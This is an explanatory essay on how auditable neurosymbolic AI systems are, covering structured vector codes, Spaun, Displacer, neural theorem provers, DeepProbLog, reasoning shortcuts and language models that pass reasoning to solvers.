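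This weakens the objection that the parts have no effects. Each edit changes every number in the vector, so the 3 has no location of its own, but replacing the 3 changes the answer the way replacing a symbol would.

The demand for guaranteed systematicity is harder to meet. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may learn an orderly code for the combinations in its training data and still handle new ones badly.

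McCoy and colleagues argue that a neural network approximates a symbol system without ever quite being one, a view that Smolensky, one of the co-authors, has held since 1988. Their most interesting evidence comes from the vector that GPT-OSS computes for the full stop at the end of a sentence. A decoder trained on these vectors reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly, and 96% when it was given the equation's approximations of the vectors instead. The equation seems to have removed noise from a structure that was already there, much as a clean-up memory does.

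This gives an auditor reason for caution as well as hope. An auditor who read the equation's version would see a neater record than the one the model used. The structure also mostly concerns the input, so knowing that the model encodes 3 as the second number in a problem doesn't reveal whether it multiplied before it added. McCoy and colleagues had to guess which roles to look for, and they leave open how networks build and process these codes. They also make no strong claim about the brain, since nobody has yet used their method on neural recordings.

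### The language of thought

Fodor had proposed in 1975 that people think in an inner language, whose sentences have parts and a grammar even though nobody speaks it. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, revived the hypothesis with evidence from five areas of psychology, including research on perception, infants and animals. They list six properties of a language of thought:

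- discrete parts
- roles that are independent of what fills them
- predicates that apply to arguments, as "needs" applies to a truck and oil
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- the ability to take part in many different inferences
- abstract content

A knowledge base has all six properties. If the brain's thoughts have them too, a machine that resembled the brain closely enough would also contain explicit symbols. The supposed trade-off between likeness to the brain and explicit symbols would then be based on a mistaken view of the brain.

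In a 2016 study by Mody and Carey, an experimenter hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then showed children that A was empty. B therefore had to contain a sticker, while C and D each only might. Children aged three and over tended to choose B, but children of two and a half didn't. Baboons later passed a similar test, which suggests that an animal without language can reason from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". The result doesn't establish the form of that reasoning, because an animal could also pass by adjusting how likely each cup seems.

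*Language and Thought* (2025) points out that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest different mental operations may use their own smaller languages, rather than arguing for a single inner language as expressive as English. The paper also treats language models as a counterexample to Fodor, who dismissed the idea that a system could learn to reason in a natural language without already having a language of thought.

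The finding that GPT-OSS has symbol-like structure doesn't support Fodor's argument here, because the model presumably acquired that structure in training. But McCoy and colleagues note that language models receive orders of magnitude more language than children do. Children may therefore not be able to acquire such structure in the same way.

Other critics objected mainly to how much credit the symbols were given. Hartshorne and co-authors agreed that language-like representations are part of the best available theory, but argued that nobody can understand them apart from the theory's other parts. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum titled their 2023 response *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, and "working hypothesis" seems about right for the present evidence. The brain may reason with something like symbols, so nobody can assume that a brain-like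 machine would lack them.

### What a tool gains by resembling a brain

Likeness to the brain is the whole aim for someone who wants to explain how people think. A model that easily stores a thousand phone numbers is a bad model of human memory, even if it is useful. An engineer building a tool needs some further reason to make it resemble the brain.

The most important benefit in 2016 was flexibility. Summers-Stay and colleagues asked their system whether 1,600 common first names belonged to men or women. The knowledge base had relevant information about only 146 of them. For the rest, the program found nearby names in the vector space and used the answers for those. This works because word2vec puts similar names close together, and it would work equally well if brains stored names in a completely different way.

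People also admire the brain for coping with damage. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that spreading a concept over many mathematical units does not by itself protect it from damage, because a computer could hold all those units on one chip. The concept has to be spread over physical space, and conventional memory can do that too. For example, engineers protect files against disk failure by storing redundant data on several disks.

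Some benefits do depend on likeness to the brain. To predict human mistakes or the effects of a brain injury, a model has to share the brain's weaknesses. A device that turns a paralysed patient's neural activity into speech has to work with that patient's neural code. Chips modelled on neurons may save energy, but this requires likeness only in the hardware, which does not determine how a program on the chip represents concepts.

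Most of the benefit of using vectors in a tool therefore comes from learning and similarity, neither of which requires the tool to resemble the brain. Vectors still conflict with auditing, because similarity also makes a correction to one item spread to others. But an engineer who makes a system somewhat less brain-like so that it is easier to audit usually removes nothing its users wanted.

### A simulated brain with a readable memory

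The premise that distributed codes leave no record of steps is the easiest to test, because one counterexample would refute it. A good candidate is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo built in 2012. It simulates 2.5 million neurons that communicate in brief spikes, as real neurons do. It takes images of digits and symbols as input and draws its answers with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks with no changes to the model between them, including copying a digit, remembering a list, counting and completing a pattern.

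To remember the list 4, 3, 2, Spaun binds each digit's vector to a vector for its position and holds the sum in a group of neurons. The designers chose how each group represents a vector, so they can work backward from the spikes:

1. Combine the neurons' activity to recover the vector.
2. Unbind the position, for example "second".
3. Compare the result with the vectors for all the digits.

If the best match is 3, then 3 is the second item in Spaun's memory. By repeating this, the designers can plot what the memory holds from moment to moment, and how clearly.

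They can also follow how each step is chosen. Spaun has a simplified version of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. This part compares the current state with a set of conditions and selects the action whose condition fits best, much as an inference engine selects a rule. A log of the memory and the selected actions would give an auditor a sequence of named steps, produced by spiking neurons with a distributed code.

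Spaun also resembles people in ways that a knowledge base doesn't. It remembers the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. It takes about 419 milliseconds to count up by one, compared with about 344 for people, whose times vary widely. On simple pattern puzzles, its adjusted score was 88%, close to the human average of 89%.

Spaun shows that a distributed code can leave a readable record, but its designers supplied the vocabulary and the conditions for each action, so it isn't evidence that the brain keeps such a record. An auditor examining a real brain would have no list of vectors to compare with the spikes. Spaun also has only about one neuron for every 34,000 in a human brain, and it couldn't learn a new task by itself.

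The same approach can, in theory, support any computation. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, used bound vectors to build a version of Lisp, a programming language that can express any program. They present this as an answer both to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for syntax and to the wish for brain-like codes. The basic operation joins two items into a pair:

pair = L ⊛ a + R ⊛ b + φ

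L and R mark the left and right items, and φ marks the result as a pair. The program scales the sum to a standard length. To get the left item back, the program unbinds L and cleans up the answer.

The comparison with the brain is weakest at the clean-up memory, which the program implements as a plain lookup table. Whenever the program forms a pair, it adds both items to the table. As lists grow, the table holds more of their content, and the vectors increasingly serve to find the right entry. The lookups are easy to log, but a table that grows with every new pair is conventional computing, and nobody has shown that the brain has an equivalent.

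Combining a brain-like code with readable steps can also limit performance. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a program that applies structured vectors to puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The program's intermediate vectors can be interpreted throughout. It solved 94.5% of one simplified set and 83.1% of another, but only 10.8% of the training puzzles and 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles in the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had scored over 75% on another set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

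### Structured vectors inside a language model

Language models have the ability that these hand-designed systems lack, so one option is to add structured vectors to them. Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, a thesis based partly on work with Eliasmith, tried this with arithmetic. The system interrupts a small language model partway through its layers:

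1. An encoder turns the model's hidden state into a structured vector.
2. The system unbinds the type of problem and the ones, tens and hundreds digits of each number.
3. An ordinary program works out the answer.
4. A decoder turns the answer into a hidden state and adds it to the original one, and the model continues.

The thesis reports that this solved 15.4 times as many problems correctly as the comparison methods, which had the model reason in writing or gave it extra training. The system intervenes only if the problem type it decodes is similar enough to a known type. None of the non-mathematical prompts tested was similar enough to trigger it, so it did not affect the model's other abilities.

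How well an auditor could rely on the record depends on the encoder. A simple linear encoder did best around layers 17 and 19, where it got an average of 0.5 digits out of three wrong. If the errors were independent, it would read a three-digit number perfectly only about 58% of the time. A larger encoder got 0.05 digits wrong, which would raise that figure to about 95% under the same assumption. It worked best at the first two layers, where the hidden states probably contain little beyond the question itself, so reading the digits there may be little different from reading them in the prompt.

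The resulting log would help an auditor find faults. If the encoder read a 7 as a 1, the log would contain a correct calculation with the wrong number, which the auditor could spot by comparing the log with the question. But the system adds its answer to a hidden state that still contains the results of the model's own computation, and later layers could produce a different answer, so the auditor would also have to check that the model's output matched the logged answer.

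The system also gets its readable steps by having a program do the arithmetic instead of the model, so the steps don't show how the model would have multiplied the numbers by itself. The structure that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS was the model's own, but it didn't include the steps. Neither project gives an auditor a readable record of reasoning that a model learned for itself.

### People's accounts of their own reasoning

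Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, suggest that the brain combines patterns with symbols in a different way, by having distributed patterns both for concepts and for the symbols that refer to them. Seeing the word "peach" produces one pattern for the string of letters and another for the fruit.

Measurements of the brain's magnetic fields can partly separate its response to a word's form from its response to the word's meaning. When people read a word, researchers can tell whether it is long or short from activity 100 to 150 milliseconds later, with 80% to 90% accuracy. By 300 milliseconds they can no longer detect its length. They can detect whether the word names a living thing starting at 150 to 200 milliseconds, and other aspects of its meaning emerge until about 450 milliseconds.

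Silver and Mitchell argue that people use symbols mainly to communicate, including with themselves. In their view, silent words help to guide and justify a person's thinking, but the reasoning itself happens in the underlying patterns. The timing evidence shows that the brain briefly represents a word's appearance, which falls far short of showing that it reasons in the way they describe. If they are right, even a complete transcript of someone's inner speech might not faithfully record how that person reached a conclusion.

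Psychologists have good evidence that people's explanations can be unfaithful. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with plausible general theories about why anyone would choose as they did.

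In a more striking example from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they mentioned later. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

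Choosing a face involves little explicit reasoning, so people might be more reliable about arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to solve logic problems and give their reasons. The researchers later presented some of these reasons as another participant's. Among people who didn't notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their answer was wrong, so people may check an argument better when they think someone else wrote it.

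These experiments are compatible with people sometimes knowing how they reached a conclusion. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud while solving a problem can report fairly accurately what they are attending to. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013 and found that participants noticed most of the swaps if an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. Reports seem least reliable when people give them afterwards, without help, about influences they never noticed.

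Whatever code the brain uses, it is therefore a poor model for an auditable machine. People make up for this by writing things down. An accountant enters each transaction in a ledger as it happens, and a colleague can check the totals without asking what the accountant was thinking. The ledger reliably records the calculation because the accountant uses its entries to work out the next figure. A machine with distributed codes could keep the same kind of record if its later steps used only the entries.

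## Hybrids that put learned vectors inside rule-based proofs

A hybrid system can keep a ledger of this kind if it uses explicit rules for the reasoning steps and learned vectors for other tasks, such as finding related terms or reading a photograph. How much an auditor can check depends mainly on where the system uses the vectors. Engineers have used them before or after the proof, within each step, as a source of facts for the rules, or only during training.

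### Vectors on either side of a proof

Displacer, a 2016 system by Summers-Stay and colleagues, connects word2vec to ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers. It gives approximate answers when Cyc lacks the facts it would need or doesn't contain a term used in the question.

In one experiment, they took a list of 346 machines from WordNet and asked for the physical parts of each. For a backhoe, Displacer went through these steps:

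1. Find the terms nearest to "backhoe" in the vector space.
2. Keep those for which Cyc lists some parts, including "bulldozer", "wrecker truck" and "shovel".
3. Ask Cyc for their parts, such as a shovel's handle and blade.
4. Carry each part over to the backhoe by analogy. For example, "shovel blade" minus "shovel" plus "backhoe" gives a vector close to "bucket loader" and "excavator".
5. Group the resulting vectors into clusters, and name each cluster after the word nearest its centre.

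The system uses vectors to choose the machines in step 1 and to draw the analogy in step 4, so Cyc's proofs come between two operations that follow no explicit rules. Summers-Stay and colleagues write that the system reasons with hand-verified facts throughout and uses analogy only at the end, but this description leaves out the use of vectors in step 1.

Cyc alone recognised 199 of the 346 machines, and Displacer recognised 294. Of the top three parts Displacer gave for each machine, 60% were correct, compared with 39% for a version that skipped the analogy and returned the parts of similar machines unchanged.

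Displacer's list of likely parts for a backhoe includes a clutch, a windshield and a submarine sandwich. The paper doesn't explain the sandwich, but the list also contains "grinder", a New England name for a submarine sandwich, so the error may have arisen when the program translated between English words and Cyc's concepts. Nothing in the output confirms this. An auditor could search Cyc's proofs for any mention of a sandwich, but if there were none, there would be no faulty rule to find.

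For questions with a single answer, Displacer averages the analogies from several neighbours. Cyc had no capital for Germany because its information predated reunification, but analogies with other countries and their capitals led to Berlin. To estimate the reliability of these answers, the researchers hid facts that Cyc had and checked Displacer's first guess. It was right 78% of the time for the place a sports team represents, 30% for capital cities and 5% for the sounds animals make. These rates help someone decide whether to rely on a type of answer, but they don't identify the premises behind a particular answer.

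Displacer never adds its guesses to Cyc. This is a considerable advantage for an auditor, because no later proof can rest on a guess and every proof in Cyc stays as easy to check as before. Summers-Stay and colleagues count it as a disadvantage, since the system can't use a guess as an intermediate step.

The vectors and the rules can also be used to check each other. On analogies about currencies, vectors alone got 35% right, Cyc alone 52% and the combination 70%. Cyc gave "singed" as the past tense of "sing". The researchers suggest flagging cases like this, where Cyc and the vectors disagree.

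### Similarity inside each step

Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, use vectors to determine whether a rule applies. NLProlog, a 2019 system by Leon Weber and colleagues, does the same with text. In these hybrids each symbol has a vector, and a process called soft unification lets two different symbols match with a score that depends on how close their vectors are.

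Suppose the clerk entered truck 43 as a "tow truck", while the rules mention only wrecker trucks. An ordinary engine would derive nothing about its engine, pistons or oil. With soft unification, the trace might look like this (the score is made up):

| Step | Statement | Rule used | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck 43 is a tow truck | none | – | – |
| 2 | Truck 43 is a road vehicle with an internal combustion engine | Rule 1 | "tow truck" with "wrecker truck" | 0.92 |
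| 3 | Truck 43 has pistons | Rule 2 | exact | 1 |
| 4 | Truck 43 needs oil | Rule 3 | exact | 1 |

A neural theorem prover gives the proof the score of its weakest match, here 0.92. If it finds several proofs, it uses the highest-scoring one.

This is a clear improvement on adding vectors for "−a + b", where a missing premise left only a small remainder in the sum. Here the trace shows which two terms the prover treated as equivalent, so an auditor can decide whether they are.

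The score is much less helpful. If truck 44 is a toy truck, and "toy truck" matches "wrecker truck" at 0.85, the prover concludes with a score of 0.85 that truck 44 needs oil. That score is not the probability that a toy truck is a wrecker truck, which is zero. It also doesn't show how many doubtful matches a proof contains, since a proof with three matches at 0.85 scores the same as one with a single match. Multiplying the match scores would distinguish the two proofs, giving 0.61 for three matches, but it wouldn't make any single score easier to explain.

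Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, treats NLProlog's proof steps as checkpoints that people can read and change while the program runs, but notes that the scoring inside each step stays opaque. A checkpoint is useful only if the later computation depends on it. In NLProlog it does by design, so an auditor who removes the match between "tow truck" and "wrecker truck" knows that this proof will fail. With a language model, researchers have to establish such dependence by experiment. Yang's paper is a proposal and reports no test of whether auditors find faults this way.

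Yang also distinguishes knowledge that comes in degrees, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, from exact knowledge, such as whether a piece of code follows its syntax. The truck example needs both kinds. A soft match between two names for a type of vehicle is often harmless, but "truck 43" and "truck 44" probably have very similar vectors, and a prover that let them match could give one truck the other's service record. An engineer therefore has to decide which symbols may match softly.

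An auditor can forbid one bad match without affecting anything else, but fixing it by moving the vector for "toy truck" away from "wrecker truck" also changes the distance between "toy truck" and every other term. Training moves the vectors to make known facts easier to prove, so two symbols with quite different meanings may end up close together because that raised the scores.

### Networks that supply the facts

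DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the matching exact and uses a neural network to supply the probabilities of some basic facts, called neural predicates. For example, given a photograph of truck 43, the network might assign a probability of 0.9 to its being a wrecker truck. DeepProbLog then applies the rules to derive what follows.

The standard demonstration adds two handwritten digits. The network gives a probability for each possible reading of each image, and a rule adds the two digits. Suppose the network hesitates between 3 and 5:

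```
            reads as 3    reads as 5
image A        0.9           0.1
image B        0.2           0.8
```

There are two ways to prove that the sum is 8. Image A could be a 3 and image B a 5, or the other way round. The program multiplies the probabilities within each proof and adds the results:

P(sum is 8) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The remaining probability goes to 6 (0.18) and 10 (0.08). An auditor can see that the answer 8 depends almost entirely on reading the images as a 3 followed by a 5, and can look at the images to check.

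Adding up the proofs works here because they exclude each other. An image can't be both a 3 and a 5. The two derivations of "truck 43 needs oil" can both hold. If the one from the truck's type has a probability of 0.9 and the one from the service record 0.5, adding them gives 1.4, which is impossible. The correct answer, if the two are independent, is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. To avoid counting anything twice, the general formula adds up complete assignments of values to the basic facts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give it in a form that, when the rules fix a single answer for each assignment, comes to

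P(y | x) = Σ_c [c and y obey the rules] · P(c | x)

Here x is the input, y is an answer, and c is one assignment, such as "A is 3 and B is 5". The bracket equals 1 if the assignment and the answer together satisfy the rules, and 0 if they don't. An answer that breaks the rules therefore has a probability of exactly zero, regardless of what the network outputs for the images.

The network can learn to read digits from sums alone, which saves a great deal of labelling. If two images are labelled only with their sum, 8, training adjusts the network so that the probability of 8 rises above 0.74, which also changes how the network reads each digit. Because the individual digits are unlabelled, training doesn't directly check whether the network reads them correctly.

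Exact calculation takes more computation as the number of assignments grows. Two digits have 100 possible readings, and two four-digit numbers have 100 million. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit that does each repeated part of the calculation only once. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, explain that evaluating such a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but that its size can grow exponentially. The underlying problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

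Some of the methods that need less computation are better for auditing than others. One kind calculates a lower and an upper limit for the probability and narrows the gap until time runs out. The result is less precise, but the probability is guaranteed to lie between the limits. Another kind trains a second network to predict the result of the exact calculation. This is fast, but the answer then comes from the second network, so listing the proofs would no longer describe how the system reached it.

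Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that these hybrids can't handle large problems. They cite a protein-design system that approximates the calculation during training, which lets it learn from examples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

### Rules that act in training

Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the same sum as a penalty during training:

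loss = −ln Σ_c [c and y obey the rules] · P(c | x)

For the two digits, the penalty is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. It would fall to zero if the network put all its probability on pairs that add up to 8. After training, the network predicts the answer directly, and engineers can delete the rules.

This makes the finished system small and fast, but it leaves no proof to audit. Marconato and colleagues point out that the network can then break the rules unless training brought the penalty to exactly zero, and even that might not carry over to new inputs. Engineers could keep the rules and use them to reject invalid answers. This would catch a sum that didn't match the network's predicted digits, but it wouldn't show how the network produced the sum.

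Logic tensor networks also turn rules into a penalty, using degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The version that Marconato and colleagues describe still uses the rules after training, unlike semantic loss, with which people often group these networks. It picks the most likely digits, then chooses the answer that best satisfies the rules. This leaves a short record of the digits it read and the rule it used.

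Allowing degrees of truth can change what a rule requires. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, give the example of a rule that someone is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. In ordinary logic, a happy person must have at least one of them. In one common fuzzy logic, truth values of 0.5 for each satisfy the rule completely, because they add up to 1. A network trained with the fuzzy version could therefore satisfy the rule while leaving both values at 0.5.

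*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places hybrids on several scales. One runs from implicit to formal reasoning, and another measures how strongly a system guarantees that it meets its requirements. DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks are somewhere in the middle of the reasoning scale. Separate scales are useful because a system can give a strong guarantee about its output without providing a readable record of its reasoning.

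### How often hybrids are explainable

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, reviewed 191 studies published up to February 2024 and rated how explainable each system was. They considered whether a person could read what passed between the neural and symbolic parts, and whether a person could follow how the system reached its decision.

| Explainability | Studies |
|---|---|
| Low | 74 |
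| Medium-low | 110 |
| Medium | 3 |
| Medium-high | 1 |
| High | 3 |

About 96% of the studies fell into the two lowest groups. Zhang and Sheng also found that several loss functions designed for hybrids had not made the models easier to interpret, as one would expect if the rules are gone by the time the system runs. All three studies in the top group used logical neural networks, in which each neuron stands for one element of a logical formula. These are localist networks, so the best ratings went to systems with little distributed representation in the reasoning part.

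The ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, and they don't measure whether anyone could use an explanation to find a mistake. They also seem to depend more on how much of a system is opaque than on whether a conclusion can be traced. One design by Furlong and Eliasmith got a low rating because it performs logical operations on vectors, although Kleyko and colleagues consider such vectors unusually transparent. A system that builds a complete proof from the output of an opaque image reader could also get a low rating. Still, the review is good evidence that the label "neurosymbolic" is a poor guide to how well people can audit a system.

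Marra and colleagues, who wrote up discussions at a workshop in October 2026, say a hybrid can typically count as interpretable by design if the complexity of its symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in its neural and symbolic parts. They add that even then, the explanation is faithful only to the symbolic part and doesn't show how the network produced the symbols. For a hybrid that adds two digits, the complexity condition is easy to meet, but it is much harder to guarantee that the network's "3" means a three.

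### Right answers from wrong symbols

A self-driving car might have a rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network identifies which of these are present in a camera image, but the training data shows only whether the car should stop. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that the network can learn to report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car still stops every time it should, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

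They call this a reasoning shortcut. The car's trace would record a red light as the reason it stopped, and a checker would find the step valid. The trace is also faithful to the rules' part of the process, since the symbol "red light" did trigger the stop. An auditor could find the fault only by comparing the symbol with the picture. McDermott's warning about names applies here, because the rules would work equally well with the two names swapped.

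The harm appears when someone uses the symbols for another purpose. Suppose engineers put the same network into an ambulance and add a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then fail to stop for people whom the network labels as red lights. A formal proof that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is on would also be misleading, because it would not cover those people.

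Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case. A network is given three images of digits, and the only requirement is that the first two add up to the third. It can always meet this requirement by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. The rule and the arithmetic are correct, but the network has learned nothing about digits.

It is possible to count the shortcuts in a small task. Let α stand for one way of assigning meanings to the images, and g for the true symbols in a training example. The number of assignments that fit the data is

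N = Σ_α Π_g [answer(α(g)) = answer(g)]

The product is 1 if α gives the right answer for every example, and 0 otherwise. One of the N assignments is intended, and the others are shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues use a task with two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. If the network reads each image separately, ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so N is 60 and there are 59 shortcuts. One of them reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes all 59. The first forces the network to read a 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the 4, 3 and 2.

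However, more data doesn't help in the pedestrian example. Even if the training set contained every combination of pedestrians and lights, swapping the two symbols would never change whether the car should stop.

### How common shortcuts are

A network won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one is possible. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks. They first used two tasks: adding two handwritten digits, and deciding whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. The training data for both tasks included every combination of symbols, and they looked only at models that fitted the answers well.

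Every model learned a shortcut on the task with bits. On addition, 96.7% of DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of semantic loss models and 100% of logic tensor networks did. When the models had to process each digit or bit separately, none learned a shortcut on either task. A network that processes both digits together can output any pair of values with the right sum, but one that processes a single digit has to give it the same value whatever the other digit is.

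Separate processing was not enough when the data left out some combinations. In another experiment, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model could then confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Each cell lists the score for the sums, then the score for the digits.

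| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Labels on digits | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels, and a penalty for using few digits | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Both, and rebuilding the image | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a remedy, models that predicted nearly all the sums correctly misidentified practically all the digits. No remedy worked well alone for any of the three systems. Semantic loss did best on the sums but remained poor on the digits even with every remedy, probably because it predicts the sum with a separate part of the network that doesn't have to use the digits.

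The researchers then tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, in which the network had to recognise 21 concepts and choose between actions such as stopping and turning left. It scored 71.4 for the actions and only 39.4 for the concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who compared only the action scores would therefore have chosen the version with less accurate concepts and worse explanations.

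Shortcuts don't fully explain the low concept score. A network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3, and some of those labels were wrong. In many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent.

### Remedies and their limits

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it brings back much of the labour that learning from answers was meant to save. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts. Engineers can use a large pretrained model to produce the labels, though Marconato and colleagues warn that such models make mistakes even on basic concepts. Engineers can also give the network a few labelled examples of each concept and have it compare new images with them. This needs far fewer labels, but it works only if images of the same concept end up close together in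 the vector space.

Engineers can also change the rules. A new rule that red and green lights never appear together helps separate red lights from pedestrians, if the data includes scenes with a pedestrian and a green light. Engineers can't sensibly change the rule for addition, but they can train a network on several tasks at once. In one of the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog's score for digits was 0 when it learned only to add, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply, and 99.8 when it learned both.

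The choice of examples still matters. When the examples pair a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, learning products as well as sums leaves three shortcuts, because swapping 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both changes neither the sums nor the products. Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview incorrectly says that no shortcuts remain in this task.

Making the network rebuild the original image from its symbols stops it from reading two different digits as the same one. It doesn't stop the network from swapping their symbols, since it can rebuild a 4 from the symbol "5" if it always uses that symbol for a 4. Measuring how many concepts a network has merged can also miss a shortcut completely, because swapping symbols doesn't merge any concepts. Rebuilding is also difficult for street scenes, which contain much more than the concepts in the rules.

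Some recent work looks for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) checks whether exactly one assignment of meanings fits the rules and data. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. For example, if a rule uses only the difference between the times on two clocks, a network can read every clock an hour late and still give correct answers. Marconato and colleagues describe another tool that estimates the number of shortcuts. An auditor can use such checks to learn that a task is risky without inspecting the network, but a clean result depends on the check's assumptions, such as the assumption that the network processes each object separately.

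Other work changes how networks and rules connect. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tied each network output to a single logical symbol and found significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks than with methods that use softer probabilities. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (October 2026) uses background knowledge of how concepts are related to steer training towards the intended meanings. According to the paper, any hybrid trained only on answers still risks reaching near-perfect accuracy through shortcuts.

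### Symbols that come with a warning

If engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to identify which symbols the system might have confused. Ordinary hybrids make this hard because they tend to be very confident even about symbols with the wrong meaning. A 2024 method called BEARS trains several networks on the same task and pushes them towards different solutions. One might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but all of them have to recognise green lights correctly to get the answers right. Averaging their outputs therefore gives low confidence about pedestrians and red lights but high confidence about green lights. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are usually enough.

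A single network often can't represent this kind of doubt, because many hybrids treat its readings as independent. Suppose two images show a 1 and a 0, and the training data records only that the digits differ. A suitably cautious system would give "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" a probability of 0.5 each. If the network gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1 and the system multiplies these probabilities, "1 and 1" gets a probability of 0.25, although it contradicts the training data. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, and that other hybrids allow their symbols to depend on one another.

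These warnings reduce the labelling work, because people can label only the concepts on which the networks disagree. An auditor can also use them to choose which lines of a trace to compare with the original image. If the trace contains "red light" but the image shows a pedestrian, the auditor can correct the symbol and rerun the rules, and everything that follows from it will be right. However, the network will probably make the same mistake on the next image until engineers retrain it. Retraining may also change its other outputs.

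## Language models that hand reasoning to a solver or proof checker

DeepProbLog and similar hybrids need a network trained for each set of symbols, such as digits or traffic lights. A large language model can make this training unnecessary, because it can read a problem in ordinary language and write the facts and rules itself. A symbolic program called a solver then derives the answer from them. For harder problems the model may also write the proof, and a proof checker tests every step.

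Either way, the auditor gets a derivation as explicit as one from a knowledge base. But the language model usually translates the problem from ordinary language into logic or code, and what the derivation is about depends on this formalisation.

### A word problem, there and back

Here is a short problem:

> The depot checks the oil only in trucks that have pistons. Electric trucks have no pistons. Truck 45 is electric. Does the depot check truck 45's oil?

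A language model might formalise it like this:

```
A1   for every X, if checked(X) then pistons(X)
A2   for every X, if electric(X) then not pistons(X)
A3   electric(truck 45)
Q    checked(truck 45)
```

The solver tests whether Q could be true. If the depot checked truck 45's oil, the truck would have pistons, by A1. But A3 and A2 imply that it has none, so Q is false. The solver also tries assuming that the depot doesn't check the oil, and finds no contradiction. If neither assumption had led to a contradiction, the correct answer would have been that the problem doesn't give enough information to decide. The language model then turns the result back into a sentence: "No, because truck 45 is electric and has no pistons."

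| Stage | Program | Faithful record? |
|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | Language model | No. The formulas are there to read, but not how the model arrived at them |
| Solving | Solver | Yes, if the solver logs its derivation |
| Translation back | Language model | No, but a reader can compare the sentence with the solver's result |

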